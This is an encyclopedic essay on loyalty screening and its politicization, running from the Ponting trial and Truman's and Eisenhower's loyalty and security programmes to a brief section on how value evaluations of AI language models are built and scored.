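# Loyalty screening and its political use, from Cold War loyalty boards to evaluations of AI values

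## What loyalty screening is and to whom an official owes loyalty

Loyalty screening is any procedure that makes a public job or contract depend on a judgment of allegiance. Most governments do some of it. They ask recruits to swear an oath, look for ties to foreign intelligence services, and appoint people who share their programme to the top of each ministry. Some democracies have gone further and examined the opinions and associations of ordinary officials, as the United States did under President Truman's Executive Order 9835 of 1947 and West Germany after a decree of 1972. In the 2020s China and the United States began to set conditions on the values that AI systems express.

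The recurring problem with loyalty screening is politicization, in which political criteria replace merit or legal criteria in choosing, keeping or directing officials. A check introduced to protect against spies can later be used to sort staff by party, even if the wording of the form stays the same. Recognizing this change requires knowing what the official is supposed to be loyal to.

### The constitution, the state and the incumbents

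An official may owe loyalty to the constitution and the law, to the state as a continuing body with secrets and security to protect, or to the incumbents, the people who now hold political office. The difference usually has no practical effect. For example, a clerk who pays out a pension correctly satisfies all three.

Federal officials in the United States swear to "support and defend the Constitution" and to "bear true faith and allegiance to the same" (*Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 3331*, 2024). The oath does not mention the President, but it includes a promise to discharge the duties of the office faithfully, and those duties ordinarily include following lawful instructions from superiors.

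British civil servants serve the Crown, which leaves more room for argument about whom they owe loyalty to. Sir William Armstrong (1970), in *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians*, saw "something of a paradox" in a service that belongs permanently to the state and also works for whichever administration is in power. He thought this was possible only under certain conditions, one of which was that each administration sees itself as elected to look after the whole community and not a section of it.

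A jury faced the paradox in 1985 at the trial of Clive Ponting, an official at the Ministry of Defence. Ponting had sent Tam Dalyell, a Labour member of Parliament, an internal document about the *General Belgrano*, an Argentine cruiser. A British submarine had sunk the ship in the Falklands War of 1982, killing more than 300 people. Margaret Thatcher's government had defended the sinking as necessary to save British lives. The document showed that the ship had been sailing away at the time, according to *Sir Anthony McCowan* (2003), The Independent's obituary of the trial judge. Prosecutors charged Ponting under the Official Secrets Act 1911, and his only possible defence was that he had a duty "in the interests of the state" to pass the document on.

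MercoPress (2003) reported Ponting's argument that his leak had kept Parliament from being misled. On this view, because ministers answer to Parliament, loyalty to the constitution required him to leak even though loyalty to the ministers forbade it. The judge, McCowan, ruled that the interests of the state meant the interests of the government of the day. If that is right, no official can serve the state by exposing a minister. The jury acquitted Ponting despite the ruling.

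McCowan had some precedent. In the Chandler case, which arose from a planned occupation of a US Air Force base in England in 1961, the House of Lords refused to let a jury decide what the state's interests were. *Briefing for Commons 2nd Reading* (2022), by the free-expression organisation Article 19, quotes Lord Pearce's view that those interests follow the policies of the state's "recognised organs of government and authority". Pearce's phrase is arguably wider than McCowan's. Parliament is also an organ of government, and Ponting's complaint was that ministers were keeping information from it.

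The acquittal is less conclusive than it seems, because juries give no reasons. Many observers attributed it to the judge's hostile handling of the case. Jonathan Aitken, in *Houdini Ponting*, attributed it to a discredited catch-all statute that jurors immediately disliked. Aitken, a Conservative member of Parliament who had himself faced legal trouble under the Act, also noted that Ponting had not appealed internally to the permanent secretary, the top official in his department, and then to the Cabinet Secretary.

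Two weeks after the verdict, Sir Robert Armstrong, by then head of the Home Civil Service, issued a reply of sorts, which Hansard printed as *Note by the Head of the Home Civil Service* (1985). He wrote that for practical purposes the Crown "means and is represented by" the government of the day, and that the civil service has no constitutional responsibility separate from it. Taken alone, this is loyalty to the incumbents, but Armstrong added that nobody should require a civil servant to do anything unlawful, and that civil servants owe their duty to elected governments "of whatever political complexion". They must behave so that the ministers of a future government could trust them just as much. Those with a fundamental objection of conscience should take it to their superiors, and if that fails, they must carry out the instruction or resign.

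Armstrong's official is therefore loyal to whoever holds office, not to particular people. A fair test of this loyalty would pass the same candidates before and after an election. Fidelity to law is similar, and means being ready to carry out lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, whoever gives them. The two differ in a case like Ponting's, where an official believes that ministers are deceiving the body they answer to. The issue is still disputed in Britain. Civil Service World's *Civil servants need to know their primary duty* describes Armstrong's position as the basis of the present civil service code, but also reports that an employment tribunal found in favour of Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official who gave the BBC information about the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan.

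### Suitability vetting, security vetting and political selection

Governments question officials for several reasons. Suitability vetting checks conduct and reliability, including whether the person is honest, sober and likely to turn up. Congress wrote an early version into the law that founded the modern US civil service, which barred anyone "habitually using intoxicating beverages to excess" (National Archives, *Pendleton Act (1883)*). Security vetting assesses the risk that the person would betray secrets, whether out of conviction or because of debt, blackmail or foreign ties. Political selection seeks people who agree with the incumbents' programme and will push it.

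The same question can serve suitability checks, security checks and political selection. A form might ask which organisations an applicant has belonged to over the past ten years. A suitability examiner compares the answer with other records to see whether the applicant is telling the truth. A security examiner looks for a group controlled by a foreign intelligence service, and a political selector looks for a party branch. The applicant has no way of knowing which of these uses will decide the outcome.

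Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*, federal managers may consider a reference only if it comes from personal knowledge or records and deals with the candidate's work or "character, loyalty, or suitability". The clause also doesn't specify what the loyalty is to.

An essay question that the federal government added to many job applications in 2025 illustrates the ambiguity. It asked how the applicant would advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, told agencies not to score the answers or use them as an ideological litmus test, but it also said that hiring managers and agency leaders would read them. In the American Federation of Government Employees' *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Stay* (2025), unions suing over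 the question argued that its only possible purpose was to test allegiance. The brief gives one side's case, and the question could have an innocent use, such as checking that a candidate knows what the agency is currently doing. Still, the unions had found a real gap, because OPM had not explained what leaders were supposed to do with the unscored answers.

### The US merit system

Under the "spoils system" of much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the presidency replaced government clerks with its own supporters, who then owed the party time and money. After a disappointed job seeker assassinated President James Garfield, Congress passed the Pendleton Act in January 1883. The act began the merit system, under which the government hires and keeps officials based on competence and the law protects them from being fired for political reasons.

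The law required open, competitive examinations that were practical and related to the duties of the post. Employees no longer had to contribute to political funds or do political work, and their superiors could not remove them for refusing. Examiners could not receive a recommendation from a member of Congress, except about the applicant's character or residence. A Civil Service Commission of three, no more than two of them from one party, supervised the system. The law at first covered only about 10 percent of the government's 132,000 employees, but according to the National Archives it now applies to most federal positions.

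A century later, the drafters of the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 believed that this system had broken down, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) explains in *Merit System Principles (5 USC § 2301)*. The act put nine merit principles into statute and created the MSPB, to which protected federal employees can appeal dismissals and demotions. One of the principles, in the U.S. Code's *Merit system principles*, requires fair treatment of employees and applicants "without regard to political affiliation".

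A list of prohibited personnel practices backs up the principles. The current list bars managers from discriminating based on political affiliation where any law, rule or regulation forbids it, coercing anyone's political activity, or punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking the law. The last ban protects one half of fidelity to law, the refusal to break it. The Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency, investigates alleged violations and can bring them before the MSPB.

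Congress excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from these protections, and it exempted the FBI, the CIA and other intelligence agencies from most of the list. The policy posts ordinarily belong to political appointees, who arrive and leave with an administration, while career staff stay on to work for the next one. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that most career employees who have served long enough can appeal a removal to the MSPB, but political appointees cannot. An official's protection therefore depends heavily on who classifies the posts, which is the issue in Schedule Policy/Career, the Trump administration's new category for career jobs that it regards as influencing policy.

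### The case for responsiveness

Responsiveness is the duty of career officials to carry out the lawful policies of an elected government. The argument for it is democratic. Voters choose between programmes, and the winners depend on thousands of unelected permanent staff to carry out theirs. The law makes these staff hard to dismiss. If they delay a policy, withhold information or do the work badly because they dislike the policy, they overrule the voters, who cannot remove them.

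Armstrong accepted all of this. Under his note, officials breach their duty if they obstruct or delay a decision merely because they disagree with it, and he expected them to carry out policies they opposed with "precisely the same energy and good will" as those they supported. This duty does not automatically entitle a government to pick or dismiss ordinary staff by party.

The U.S. Supreme Court took up that further step in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). Richard Elrod, a Democrat, had succeeded a Republican as sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, and dismissed Republican employees who could not find a Democratic sponsor. His side argued that staff of the other party might undermine policies that the electorate had approved. The plurality called this argument "not without force" but would allow political dismissals only in policymaking positions, where employees could do real damage to the government's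 programme. The government would have to show that a given job was one of these. For other jobs, the plurality doubted that political differences lead to bad work. Some of the dismissed employees got their jobs back once they produced sponsorship letters, which weakened the argument that they were a threat to policy. In 1990 the Court extended the rule to hiring, promotion and transfer, a decision that Johnson and Libecap discuss in *Courts, a Protected Bureaucracy, and Reinventing Government*.

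Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He thought patronage had opened politics to people outside an "aristocratic" class, and that the hope of a job still kept local parties active between elections. He also doubted that the exception for policymakers would help much in a sheriff's office, where few employees make policy. The plurality conceded that "no clear line" separates policymaking jobs from the rest.

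The argument about obstruction is separate from Powell's defence of parties and harder to answer. It depends on whether beliefs predict behaviour. A government can already discipline an employee who demonstrably sabotages a policy. But slow work and careful work look much alike from outside, so incumbents who suspect obstruction are tempted to screen for attitudes that they think predict it. If those attitudes are poor predictors, incumbents lose competent staff and gain little. The plurality based its doubts on precedent and the case record, neither of which measures how often career staff obstruct.

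### Value evaluations of language models

A value evaluation tests how an AI model responds or acts in situations involving values, politics or law. Evaluators start with a set of prompts, the texts the model must respond to. These may be direct questions ("Should the government raise the minimum wage?"), requests for an essay or a joke about a politician, or a simulated job in which the model receives an instruction of doubtful legality and has software tools it could use to carry it out. Evaluators usually run each prompt several times because the model's answers may vary. They then score the responses, using a human grader, a keyword filter or a second model. The scoring rule might award a point for presenting both sides, for refusing, or for matching an approved answer. Finally, they set a threshold for passing, such as 95 acceptable answers in 100. Politics can influence every stage.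 The same transcript can pass under a rule that rewards balance and fail under one that rewards agreement with official policy, and readers can learn little from a threshold without seeing the prompts.

### Four questions, and a change of government

Testing an official is very different from testing an AI model, but four questions apply to both. Does the procedure measure conduct, associations, stated opinions, or predicted behaviour? Is the standard set by a legislature, a court, an agency, or the incumbents themselves? Who judges the individual case, and does that person answer to the incumbents? Can the screened party contest the facts, the standard, or only the paperwork? For an AI model, that party is normally the company that supplies it.

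To convict Ponting, the Crown had to prove that he had leaked information, not that he held a particular opinion. Parliament had set the legal standard in 1911, though its wording was loose enough for a judge to equate the interests of the state with those of the government. A jury decided the case, and Ponting could dispute both the facts and the meaning of the law in open court. Few people who fail a loyalty screening have comparable protections.

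One way to check for politicization is to ask whether the passing answers would change if another party took office and the law stayed the same. This may be called the change-of-government question. A candidate asked whether they would carry out a lawful policy they disliked should answer yes under any government. But if a candidate must name a presidential policy that matters to them and explain how they would promote it, and the answer affects the decision, a good reply under one president could lead to rejection under the next. The test applies to the passing answers rather than the text of the question because the wording, which refers neutrally to "the President", need not change.

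The passing answers in a loyalty screening can change with the government for legitimate reasons. An official who advises the public on immigration rules has to know the current policy, and the correct account of it will change when the government does. The right choice for a political appointee will also change, because the job requires sharing the government's programme. A difference in the passing answers is a reason to check what the post requires, and it counts against the screening only if the post doesn't require that difference.

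The misses are more serious. A legislature can pass a partisan law, such as one that bars members of a named opposition party from public employment. A test that enforces this law faithfully will give the same results after an election, because the bias is in the law, which the question holds fixed. The question also misses an orthodoxy that the main parties share. If they all regard some small movement as disloyal, its members fail under every likely government. Officials can also apply a neutrally worded test only to people they already distrust. The bias is then in the choice of whom to test, and only records of who was and wasn't tested would reveal it. Finally, in a state where one party holds power permanently and writes the law, a change of government with the law unchanged is almost unimaginable, so the question is of little use.

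## Truman's loyalty boards, 1947 to 1953

Loyalty checks on US federal employees began during the Second World War. President Harry Truman made them a permanent system with Executive Order 9835, which he signed on March 21, 1947. The order required the government to investigate everyone entering a civilian job in the executive branch and to check the roughly two million people who already worked there. President Eisenhower replaced the system in 1953 with Executive Order 10450.

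### Why Truman issued the order

Soviet espionage in North America was real. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector, had exposed a spy ring in Canada, and several cases involving American federal workers had come to light. Intelligence files opened in the 1990s showed that more than 300 American Communists, including some government employees, had passed information to the Soviets, mostly during World War II. Storrs (2015), in *McCarthyism and the Second Red Scare*, notes that historians still disagree about how much damage the informants did and whether all of them understood that they were spying.

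Conservatives in Congress had been accusing New Deal agencies of harbouring Communists since the late 1930s, and in 1943 they tried to remove three officials by cutting off their salaries. The Supreme Court struck this down in *United States v. Lovett* (1946) as punishment without trial. The same year, a House committee reported that the existing loyalty checks were inadequate. *Loyalty Among Government Employees* (Emerson and Helfeld, 1948) called the report "a blunt threat to the executive" that Congress would do the job itself if the executive did not. The Republicans won control of Congress in November 1946 after campaigning on the issue of Communists in government.

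That month Truman appointed a temporary commission on employee loyalty. According to a reference article from EBSCO, Attorney General Tom Clark and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), helped push it towards a strict programme, though by most accounts the administration did not think Communist subversion was a major problem but felt it had to respond. The encyclopedia entry *Loyalty-Security Programs* likewise says Truman aimed to prevent harsher action by Congress.

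Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, concludes that the loyalty programme was primarily a legislative initiative, even though the executive branch ran it. In his account, Congress wanted to regain some of the control over federal staff that it had lost since the days of patronage. The pressure to screen officials therefore came largely from the President's opponents.

### From the name check to the Review Board

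The process began with a name check, in which agencies sent the FBI their employees' names and the FBI compared them with its records. For job applicants, investigators also consulted the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, local police, schools and former employers.

Derogatory information about an applicant's loyalty led to a full field investigation, in which agents questioned people who knew the applicant. For current employees, the head of the agency decided how much further to investigate.

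The results went to a loyalty board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency. Many cases ended there without a hearing. According to *Report on Loyalty Security Performance* by Snow, the chairman of the State Department's board, that board received 745 loyalty and security cases between 1947 and 1952, sent written questions 285 times and held 97 hearings. An employee who faced charges could bring a lawyer and call witnesses. The agency had to describe the charges only as specifically as it thought security allowed, and it could suspend the employee while the case was pending.

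An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to the Loyalty Review Board, a central body within the Civil Service Commission. The Review Board's recommendations were formally only advisory. In a November 1947 statement, reproduced by the Truman Library (1947), Truman said its members were outstanding citizens with "no ax to grind". He also promised that rumour, gossip or suspicion would not be enough to dismiss anyone.

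The order's rules on informants made that promise hard to keep. The FBI could withhold an informant's name if it stated in writing that secrecy was essential and gave the agency enough information to judge the informant's reliability. The employee had no right to know the informant's identity. Keeping the promise therefore depended largely on how closely the boards examined what the FBI gave them.

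### The grounds for disloyalty and the Attorney General's list

The Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835* lists six kinds of activity that a board could consider:

- sabotage, espionage, or knowingly associating with spies or saboteurs
- treason or sedition, or advocating either
- advocating revolution or force to change the constitutional form of government
- deliberately disclosing confidential documents without authority, in circumstances that might indicate disloyalty
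- acting in the interests of another government in preference to those of the United States
- membership in, affiliation with or "sympathetic association" with an organisation on the Attorney General's list

Almost any employer with secrets to protect would worry about most of these. But the last allowed a board to infer disloyalty from a person's associates, and the order did not define "sympathetic association".

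The Attorney General could list any group that he found to be totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, or to favour violence or unconstitutional change. The government had kept such a list since the early 1940s but now published it for the first time. Truman insisted that membership was "simply one piece of evidence" and would not automatically lead to dismissal. However, the Review Board told agency boards to treat the Attorney General's conclusion about a group as binding, so an employee could deny belonging to a listed group but could not argue that the group was harmless.

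The groups had no hearing either. Three of them sued, and on April 30, 1951 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to three in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath*. The five justices in the majority each wrote separately, and several thought the government owed a group notice and a hearing before branding it disloyal. The ruling allowed the groups to pursue their lawsuits, but it did not abolish the list.

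The list also gave each Attorney General, a political appointee, considerable power over the standard, because he could add or remove groups without any change in the law. An employee could then fail because of a group that had been unobjectionable when they joined it. This was a serious risk for people who had been politically active in the 1930s, when the Communist Party cooperated with non-communists against fascism. Storrs puts the party's membership at about 75,000 in 1938, with many times that number taking part in the causes it supported, and not all of them knew that Communists were involved. Membership in one of these groups was therefore weak evidence that a person was a Communist, and even weaker evidence that they were a spy.

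### From "reasonable grounds" to "reasonable doubt"

Under the original order, an agency could remove someone if, "on all the evidence, reasonable grounds exist for belief" that they were disloyal. Some employees won under this test. According to the court in *Jason v. Summerfield* (1954), the Review Board overruled both a department's loyalty board and the Postmaster General in November 1950, finding no reasonable grounds for thinking a postal employee disloyal. The Postmaster General agreed to restore him to his job.

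Critics looking for more subversives wanted a stricter rule. On April 28, 1951, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) changed the test to whether "there is a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". The evidence and the list of grounds stayed the same.

Suppose a file contains a report that an employee once attended Communist meetings, the employee denies it, and the board has no other evidence on the point. Under the first test the board should keep the employee, because it has no good reason to believe the report over the denial. Under the second it should dismiss the employee, because it cannot rule the report out. The reference work *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)* describes this as effectively shifting the burden of proof. As Snow put it, the Department got "the benefit of the doubt", whereas in a criminal trial reasonable doubt protects the accused.

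By Snow's figures, his board made three adverse findings on loyalty in five years, all after the change. But it had always used the reasonable-doubt test to decide whether someone was a security risk, and it had ruled against 15 other people on that basis in cases where loyalty was also at issue. At the State Department, then, part of the effect of the change was to let the board attach a worse label to people it could already remove.

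### The hearing of Dorothy Bailey

Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the US Employment Service. She began working for the government in 1939, lost her job in a staff cut in 1947, and returned in 1948 on condition that she pass an investigation. Time reported her salary as $8,000 a year. Her case is unusually well documented because she took it to court, and the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950) reproduces parts of the record.

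In July 1948 a regional loyalty board of the Civil Service Commission sent her a list of questions. The Commission said it had information that she was or had been a Communist Party member, had attended party meetings, had associated with known Communists, and had belonged to two groups on the Attorney General's list, the American League for Peace and Democracy and the Washington Committee for Democratic Action. It gave no dates, places or names of informants.

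Under oath, Bailey denied everything except having briefly belonged to the League. She also said she had gone to one Communist meeting in 1932 for a student seminar on party platforms. At the hearing, her pastor and three officials from her agency spoke for her, and nobody testified against her. The board nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe her disloyal, told her agency to dismiss her, and barred her from civil service examinations for three years.

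She appealed to the Loyalty Review Board with affidavits from about 70 people. Her evidence showed that she had taken positions the Communist Party opposed, such as supporting the Marshall Plan and criticising the Soviet Union in 1940, during its pact with Nazi Germany. She had also urged her union's officers to sign declarations that they were not Communists.

The Review Board's members read parts of the secret reports aloud. One informant placed Bailey in the Communist Party as early as 1935. Another inferred her membership from the people she knew. Her lawyer asked whether the statements were under oath, and the chairman, Seth Richardson, didn't think so. Bailey also wanted to know whether the informants had been active in her union, whose factional quarrels might have given someone a motive to lie. Richardson replied that he hadn't "the slightest knowledge as to who they were". He could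 say only that the FBI had certified five or six of them as experienced and entirely reliable.

The Review Board upheld the dismissal in February 1949. Bailey could present her own evidence but could not test the evidence against her. An innocent employee and a guilty one would both have denied the charge and brought character witnesses, so such a hearing could do little to tell them apart. Her dismissal came under the original "reasonable grounds" test, which suggests that the wording of the standard mattered less than whether the board would rely on anonymous reports.

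### The defenders' case

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Bailey's dismissal by two votes to one. Judge E. Barrett Prettyman's majority opinion is probably the best defence of the programme. He conceded that Bailey had not had a trial "in any sense of the word", but he denied that she was entitled to one. He reasoned that the Constitution gives nobody a right to a government job, and that without a law to the contrary the President could have dismissed her without giving a reason. Even the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912, the main law protecting civil servants at the time, expressly stated that no hearing was required, so on this view the loyalty boards gave employees more than the law required.

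Prettyman also thought disloyalty was different from other misconduct. Keeping a suspected thief on staff would do limited harm, he argued, but infiltration of the civil service had become a recognised way of overthrowing governments. If the courts forced the President to name informants, he would have to choose between keeping someone he reasonably suspected and revealing how the government detected disloyalty. The court did strike down the three-year ban, which it considered the kind of punishment *Lovett* had forbidden.

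Judge Henry Edgerton, who dissented, accepted that informants could remain anonymous, but he thought the government then had to find other evidence or clear the employee. This would sometimes mean keeping a suspected employee on the job, which Prettyman wanted to avoid. But Bailey had no access to state secrets, and Edgerton pointed out that nobody had suggested how a training officer could endanger national security. Clearing her by mistake would therefore have done little harm. Prettyman's argument about informants is much more persuasive for someone who handles codes or weapons designs, but the order applied the same loyalty standard to every job.

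Prettyman went further and said that nothing in the Constitution stopped a president from dismissing employees for their political beliefs. In 1951 the Supreme Court divided equally in *Bailey v. Richardson*, which left the lower court's ruling in place. Justice Tom Clark, who as Attorney General had pressed for the programme and issued its list, took no part. The Court ruled in *McGrath* on the same day, and Justice Robert Jackson complained that it was protecting organisations better than individuals. The Court rejected Prettyman's position for most government jobs in *Elrod v. Burns* in 1976.

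Harry Kalven, a law professor writing in the Indiana Law Journal, defended the people who ran the boards. He thought they were not perfectly qualified for a new and difficult task but had done it conscientiously, without a witch-hunter's animus. The high rate of clearance supports him. But even a conscientious board cannot tell whether an informant is lying if it doesn't know who the informant is, which was the problem in Bailey's case.

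### Questions about books, race and friends

Edgerton's dissent includes examples of what boards asked, most of them from an article by Robert Cushman, a professor of government at Cornell. Boards asked employees which books, magazines and newspapers they read and whether they thought Russian communism would succeed. One employee had to explain an album of records by Paul Robeson, the Black singer and left-wing activist. Another was asked whether they ever entertained Black guests at home. One board suggested that someone who had lived next door to a member of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, was therefore that person's close associate.

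A member of Bailey's regional board asked her whether she had written to the Red Cross about "the segregation of blood", meaning its separation by the donor's race. When she began to mention the medical position, he interrupted to ask for her own view. She said she had no personal opinion.

Critics selected these examples, so they don't show how often boards asked such questions, but they fit with other evidence. The journalist Clay Risen writes that dozens of Black employees faced invasive investigations because of their civil rights activity, and that the same happened to supporters of organised labour.

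Questions about race were a poor test of Communist Party membership. The party had campaigned loudly against lynching and poll taxes, so a board might treat support for racial equality as a sign of hidden membership. But the party was tiny compared with the number of Americans who supported racial equality, so nearly everyone identified this way would have been innocent. The questions also penalised people for an opinion that had nothing to do with espionage.

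The change-of-government question would not have revealed this problem. A Democratic president ran the programme and Republicans in Congress wanted it stricter, so answers that satisfied a board in 1948 would probably have satisfied one under a Republican president too.

### How many people lost their jobs

Totals for the programme differ widely between accounts. By one common count, the government checked about 3 million people and dismissed some 300. Risen gives larger numbers for Truman's programme as a whole, and The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* covers a full decade, including several years under Eisenhower.

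| Count | Period | People checked | Dismissed | Resigned or withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common short count | Part of the Truman years, probably | About 3 million | About 300 | Not given |
| Risen | Truman's programme, five and a half years | 4.76 million | 560 | 6,828 |
| The Week | 1947 to 1956 | More than 5 million | 2,700 | 12,000 |

The short count is probably an earlier running total for the same programme. Risen counts checks on 2 million existing employees and about 500,000 new hires a year, and he includes applicants who withdrew among the resignations. The decade-long count is higher mainly because Eisenhower's programme removed people on broader security grounds. The Civil Service Commission once reported 8,008 separations of "security risks", of which 5,912 had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of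 Federal Loyalty Program*.

The Week reports about 25,000 in-depth investigations over the decade, while Risen counts 26,236 FBI investigations in just over half that time, so the two counts must be based on different records or definitions. Risen's count is the better one to use for Truman's programme alone.

By that count, about 12 people resigned or withdrew for each one the government dismissed. It's unclear how many left because of the investigation. At the State Department, 51 people left before the board reached a decision, and the board had already voted to bring charges against at least 20 of them. The dismissal figures therefore understate the programme's effect, but counting every resignation as forced would overstate it.

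Neither Risen nor The Week reports that the screening found any spies. Defenders replied that it deterred subversives from applying, which is possible but very hard to test. The screening also started late, since most of the known espionage took place during the war. It relied heavily on memberships and acquaintances, which a competent spy would have been careful to hide.

### What federal employees stopped doing

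*Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (Jahoda and Cook, 1952), a study by two social psychologists at New York University, provides the best contemporary evidence about everyone else. It reports long interviews with 70 professional-grade federal employees in Washington, from more than a dozen agencies, and 15 university teachers. Interviewers began with a hypothetical case in which a colleague of unquestioned loyalty learns that a friendly neighbour has been accused of being a communist. The colleague has also just received a decent job offer from outside the government. The interviewers asked whether the colleague should take the job, go to the security officers, or wait.

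Most of those interviewed thought some security measures were necessary, but many had become more careful or knew people who had. One had burned old copies of the left-wing magazine *New Masses* when moving house. Several thought it safer to buy *The Nation* at a newsstand than to be on its subscriber list. One man took an earlier bus to work because passengers on his usual one discussed politics. Another recalled that his office used to debate whether the United Nations should admit Communist China, and said he would not believe his ears if anyone argued for admitting it now.

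People also avoided joining organisations, because a group that was acceptable might later appear on the Attorney General's list. When the interviewers asked who was likely to attract unfounded suspicion, members of voluntary organisations came up especially often, among Republicans as well as Democrats. Clearance did not always end the trouble, because colleagues remained wary and the same charges could come back when an employee changed departments. Many innocent people went through this, since full investigations cleared about 60 employees for every one they did not, by an official estimate that Jahoda and Cook cite.

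Employees' reactions varied. One man said he had changed nothing and would fight any charge on principle. Another approved of the investigations because they made people more careful about their associates. A third was dismayed to catch himself looking around before he talked politics. Employees seemed less affected if they trusted their superiors to support them, although senior officials expected less support from above than junior ones did.

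The study has serious limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledged. They did not try to select a representative sample, and they interviewed willing people they had reached through personal introductions. They had no comparable interviews from before 1947. Employees also tended to group the loyalty boards with congressional hearings and Senator Joseph McCarthy's speeches, so it is difficult to say how much of the caution the boards caused. The interviews are good evidence that this kind of self-censorship happened, but not of how common it was. A later article, *Morale in the Federal Civil Service*, remarked that apparently nobody else had since been in a position to assess the psychological effects.

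There is some evidence that policy suffered as well. According to the University of Iowa's *Landon Storrs*, Storrs's 2012 book used newly declassified records to argue that the programme rigidly constrained policymaking. One of Jahoda and Cook's interviewees described a possible mechanism when he said his department would not hire a new person if there was "the vaguest doubt that he is anything but a conservative", and never had to tell rejected applicants why.

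### John Service and the China specialists

Experts on China were especially vulnerable to loyalty investigations. After the Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, critics blamed American diplomats who had reported on the weakness of the losing Nationalist side. John Service, a Foreign Service officer, was one of the most prominent. In 1945 he had lent copies of some of his reports to the editor of *Amerasia*, a left-leaning journal. The FBI arrested him, but a grand jury declined to indict him.

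In February 1950 McCarthy claimed that 205 known Communists worked in the State Department. He eventually named 61 people who were or became employees there. Snow's board had cleared 34 of them before he made the claim. By the end of 1952, four of the 61 had lost their eligibility for employment. Snow's board ruled against two on security grounds, and the Review Board ruled against Service and John Carter Vincent, another China specialist, on loyalty grounds.

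The State Department had repeatedly cleared Service, but the Review Board took over the case and in December 1951 found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, based on the *Amerasia* disclosures. Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him the same day. Unlike Bailey, Service had admitted the conduct at issue, and unauthorised disclosure was one of the six grounds in the order. It was still disputed whether an indiscretion six years earlier was evidence of disloyalty, and the new standard made it easier to rule against him.

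The Review Board audited decisions in the employee's favour, a practice it called a post-audit, and rarely overturned them. Of the 575 State Department decisions it audited, it sent back 19 and reversed two. But Truman's order had given it authority only over cases in which an agency board recommended dismissal. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Peters v. Hobby* (1955). John Peters was a Yale professor of medicine who occasionally advised the Public Health Service. His agency had cleared him twice before the Review Board ruled against him, partly on the word of informants he could not identify. The Court held that the Review Board had no power to reopen the case, and so avoided deciding whether the use of secret informants was constitutional.

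In 1957, the Supreme Court ruled for Service in *Service v. Dulles*, holding that the State Department had violated its own procedures. Congress had given the Secretary of State discretion to dismiss employees, but the department's regulations required a decision on the full record, and Acheson had relied on the Review Board's opinion without reading the evidence. The Court did not decide whether Service was loyal or whether the loyalty standard was lawful.

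Handler sees a paradox in cases like this, because a programme meant to purge the civil service ended up strengthening its legal protection when the courts began to hold agencies to their own rules on dismissal. He cautions against overstating this, since many officials from the New Deal era had resigned rather than face questions about their politics. A ruling on procedure also does little for someone whose agency follows its rules, as Bailey's case had shown. Service returned to the State Department in 1957, almost six years after his dismissal.

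## Eisenhower's security program and the courts, 1953 to 1975

Republicans had campaigned in 1952 on the charge that Truman tolerated Communists in government, and President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's loyalty program within a hundred days of taking office. Since 1951, agencies had asked whether there was a reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) abolished the Loyalty Review Board and required agencies to ask instead whether employing the person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a test that an employee could fail even if nobody doubted their loyalty.

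### From loyalty to security

The new standard grew out of a law that the Defense Department had requested in 1950. Its officials told Congress that an indiscreet employee could do as much damage as a disloyal one, but that the loyalty boards could remove only the disloyal. Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, described an employee whom the Navy had cleared of disloyalty but who spent time with his wife's Communist relatives. He accepted the Navy's offer of a job in another part of the country, away from sensitive material. Kimball wanted the power to dismiss such a person if he refused to move. Lay (1954) sent this testimony to the National Security Council in *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, along with a Civil Service Commission report on how the new programme was working.

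Kimball's argument is sound for people who handle secrets, since a leak does the same harm whatever the motive. But it implies that the risk depends on the job as well as the person. Felix Larkin, who spoke for the Defense Department, said the department would first try to find these employees work where they posed no risk. Congress gave the power to eleven agencies, most of them concerned with the military or weapons, and let the President add others. Eisenhower added the rest of the government. By March 1954 the Commission was asking the Attorney General whether a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital or an animal attendant at the National Zoo could be a security risk.

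Eisenhower's order kept most of Truman's grounds for disloyalty but listed a new set of grounds about character first. Investigators were to look for dishonest, immoral or "notoriously disgraceful" conduct, habitual drinking to excess, drug addiction, "sexual perversion", serious mental illness without proof of a cure, and anything that might expose a person to coercion. The order did not mention debt, but an agency could treat it as a sign of unreliability or a source of pressure. Time counted debtors among the people removed. In October 1953 Eisenhower made it a further ground to refuse to answer a congressional committee's questions about disloyalty or misconduct by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination.

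Whether the character grounds applied depended on "the relation of the Government employment to the national security". The grounds about politics and associations had no such limit. In principle, then, heavy drinking counted less against a zoo attendant than against a code clerk, but membership of a Communist group counted against both.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956), a committee set up under Truman had recommended a single programme based on suitability, partly to protect the reputations of the people it removed. Unreliable employees could have been dismissed as unsuitable without being called a danger to the country. Under Eisenhower's order, a clerk dismissed for drinking could be given the same label as a suspected spy.

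### What agency heads could do

Under the 1950 law and the order, an agency head could suspend an employee immediately and without pay, investigate as much as he thought necessary, and then dismiss them. Nobody outside the agency could overrule him. Congress had rejected proposals for an outside review board because it did not want anyone to force a department to keep someone its head considered a risk.

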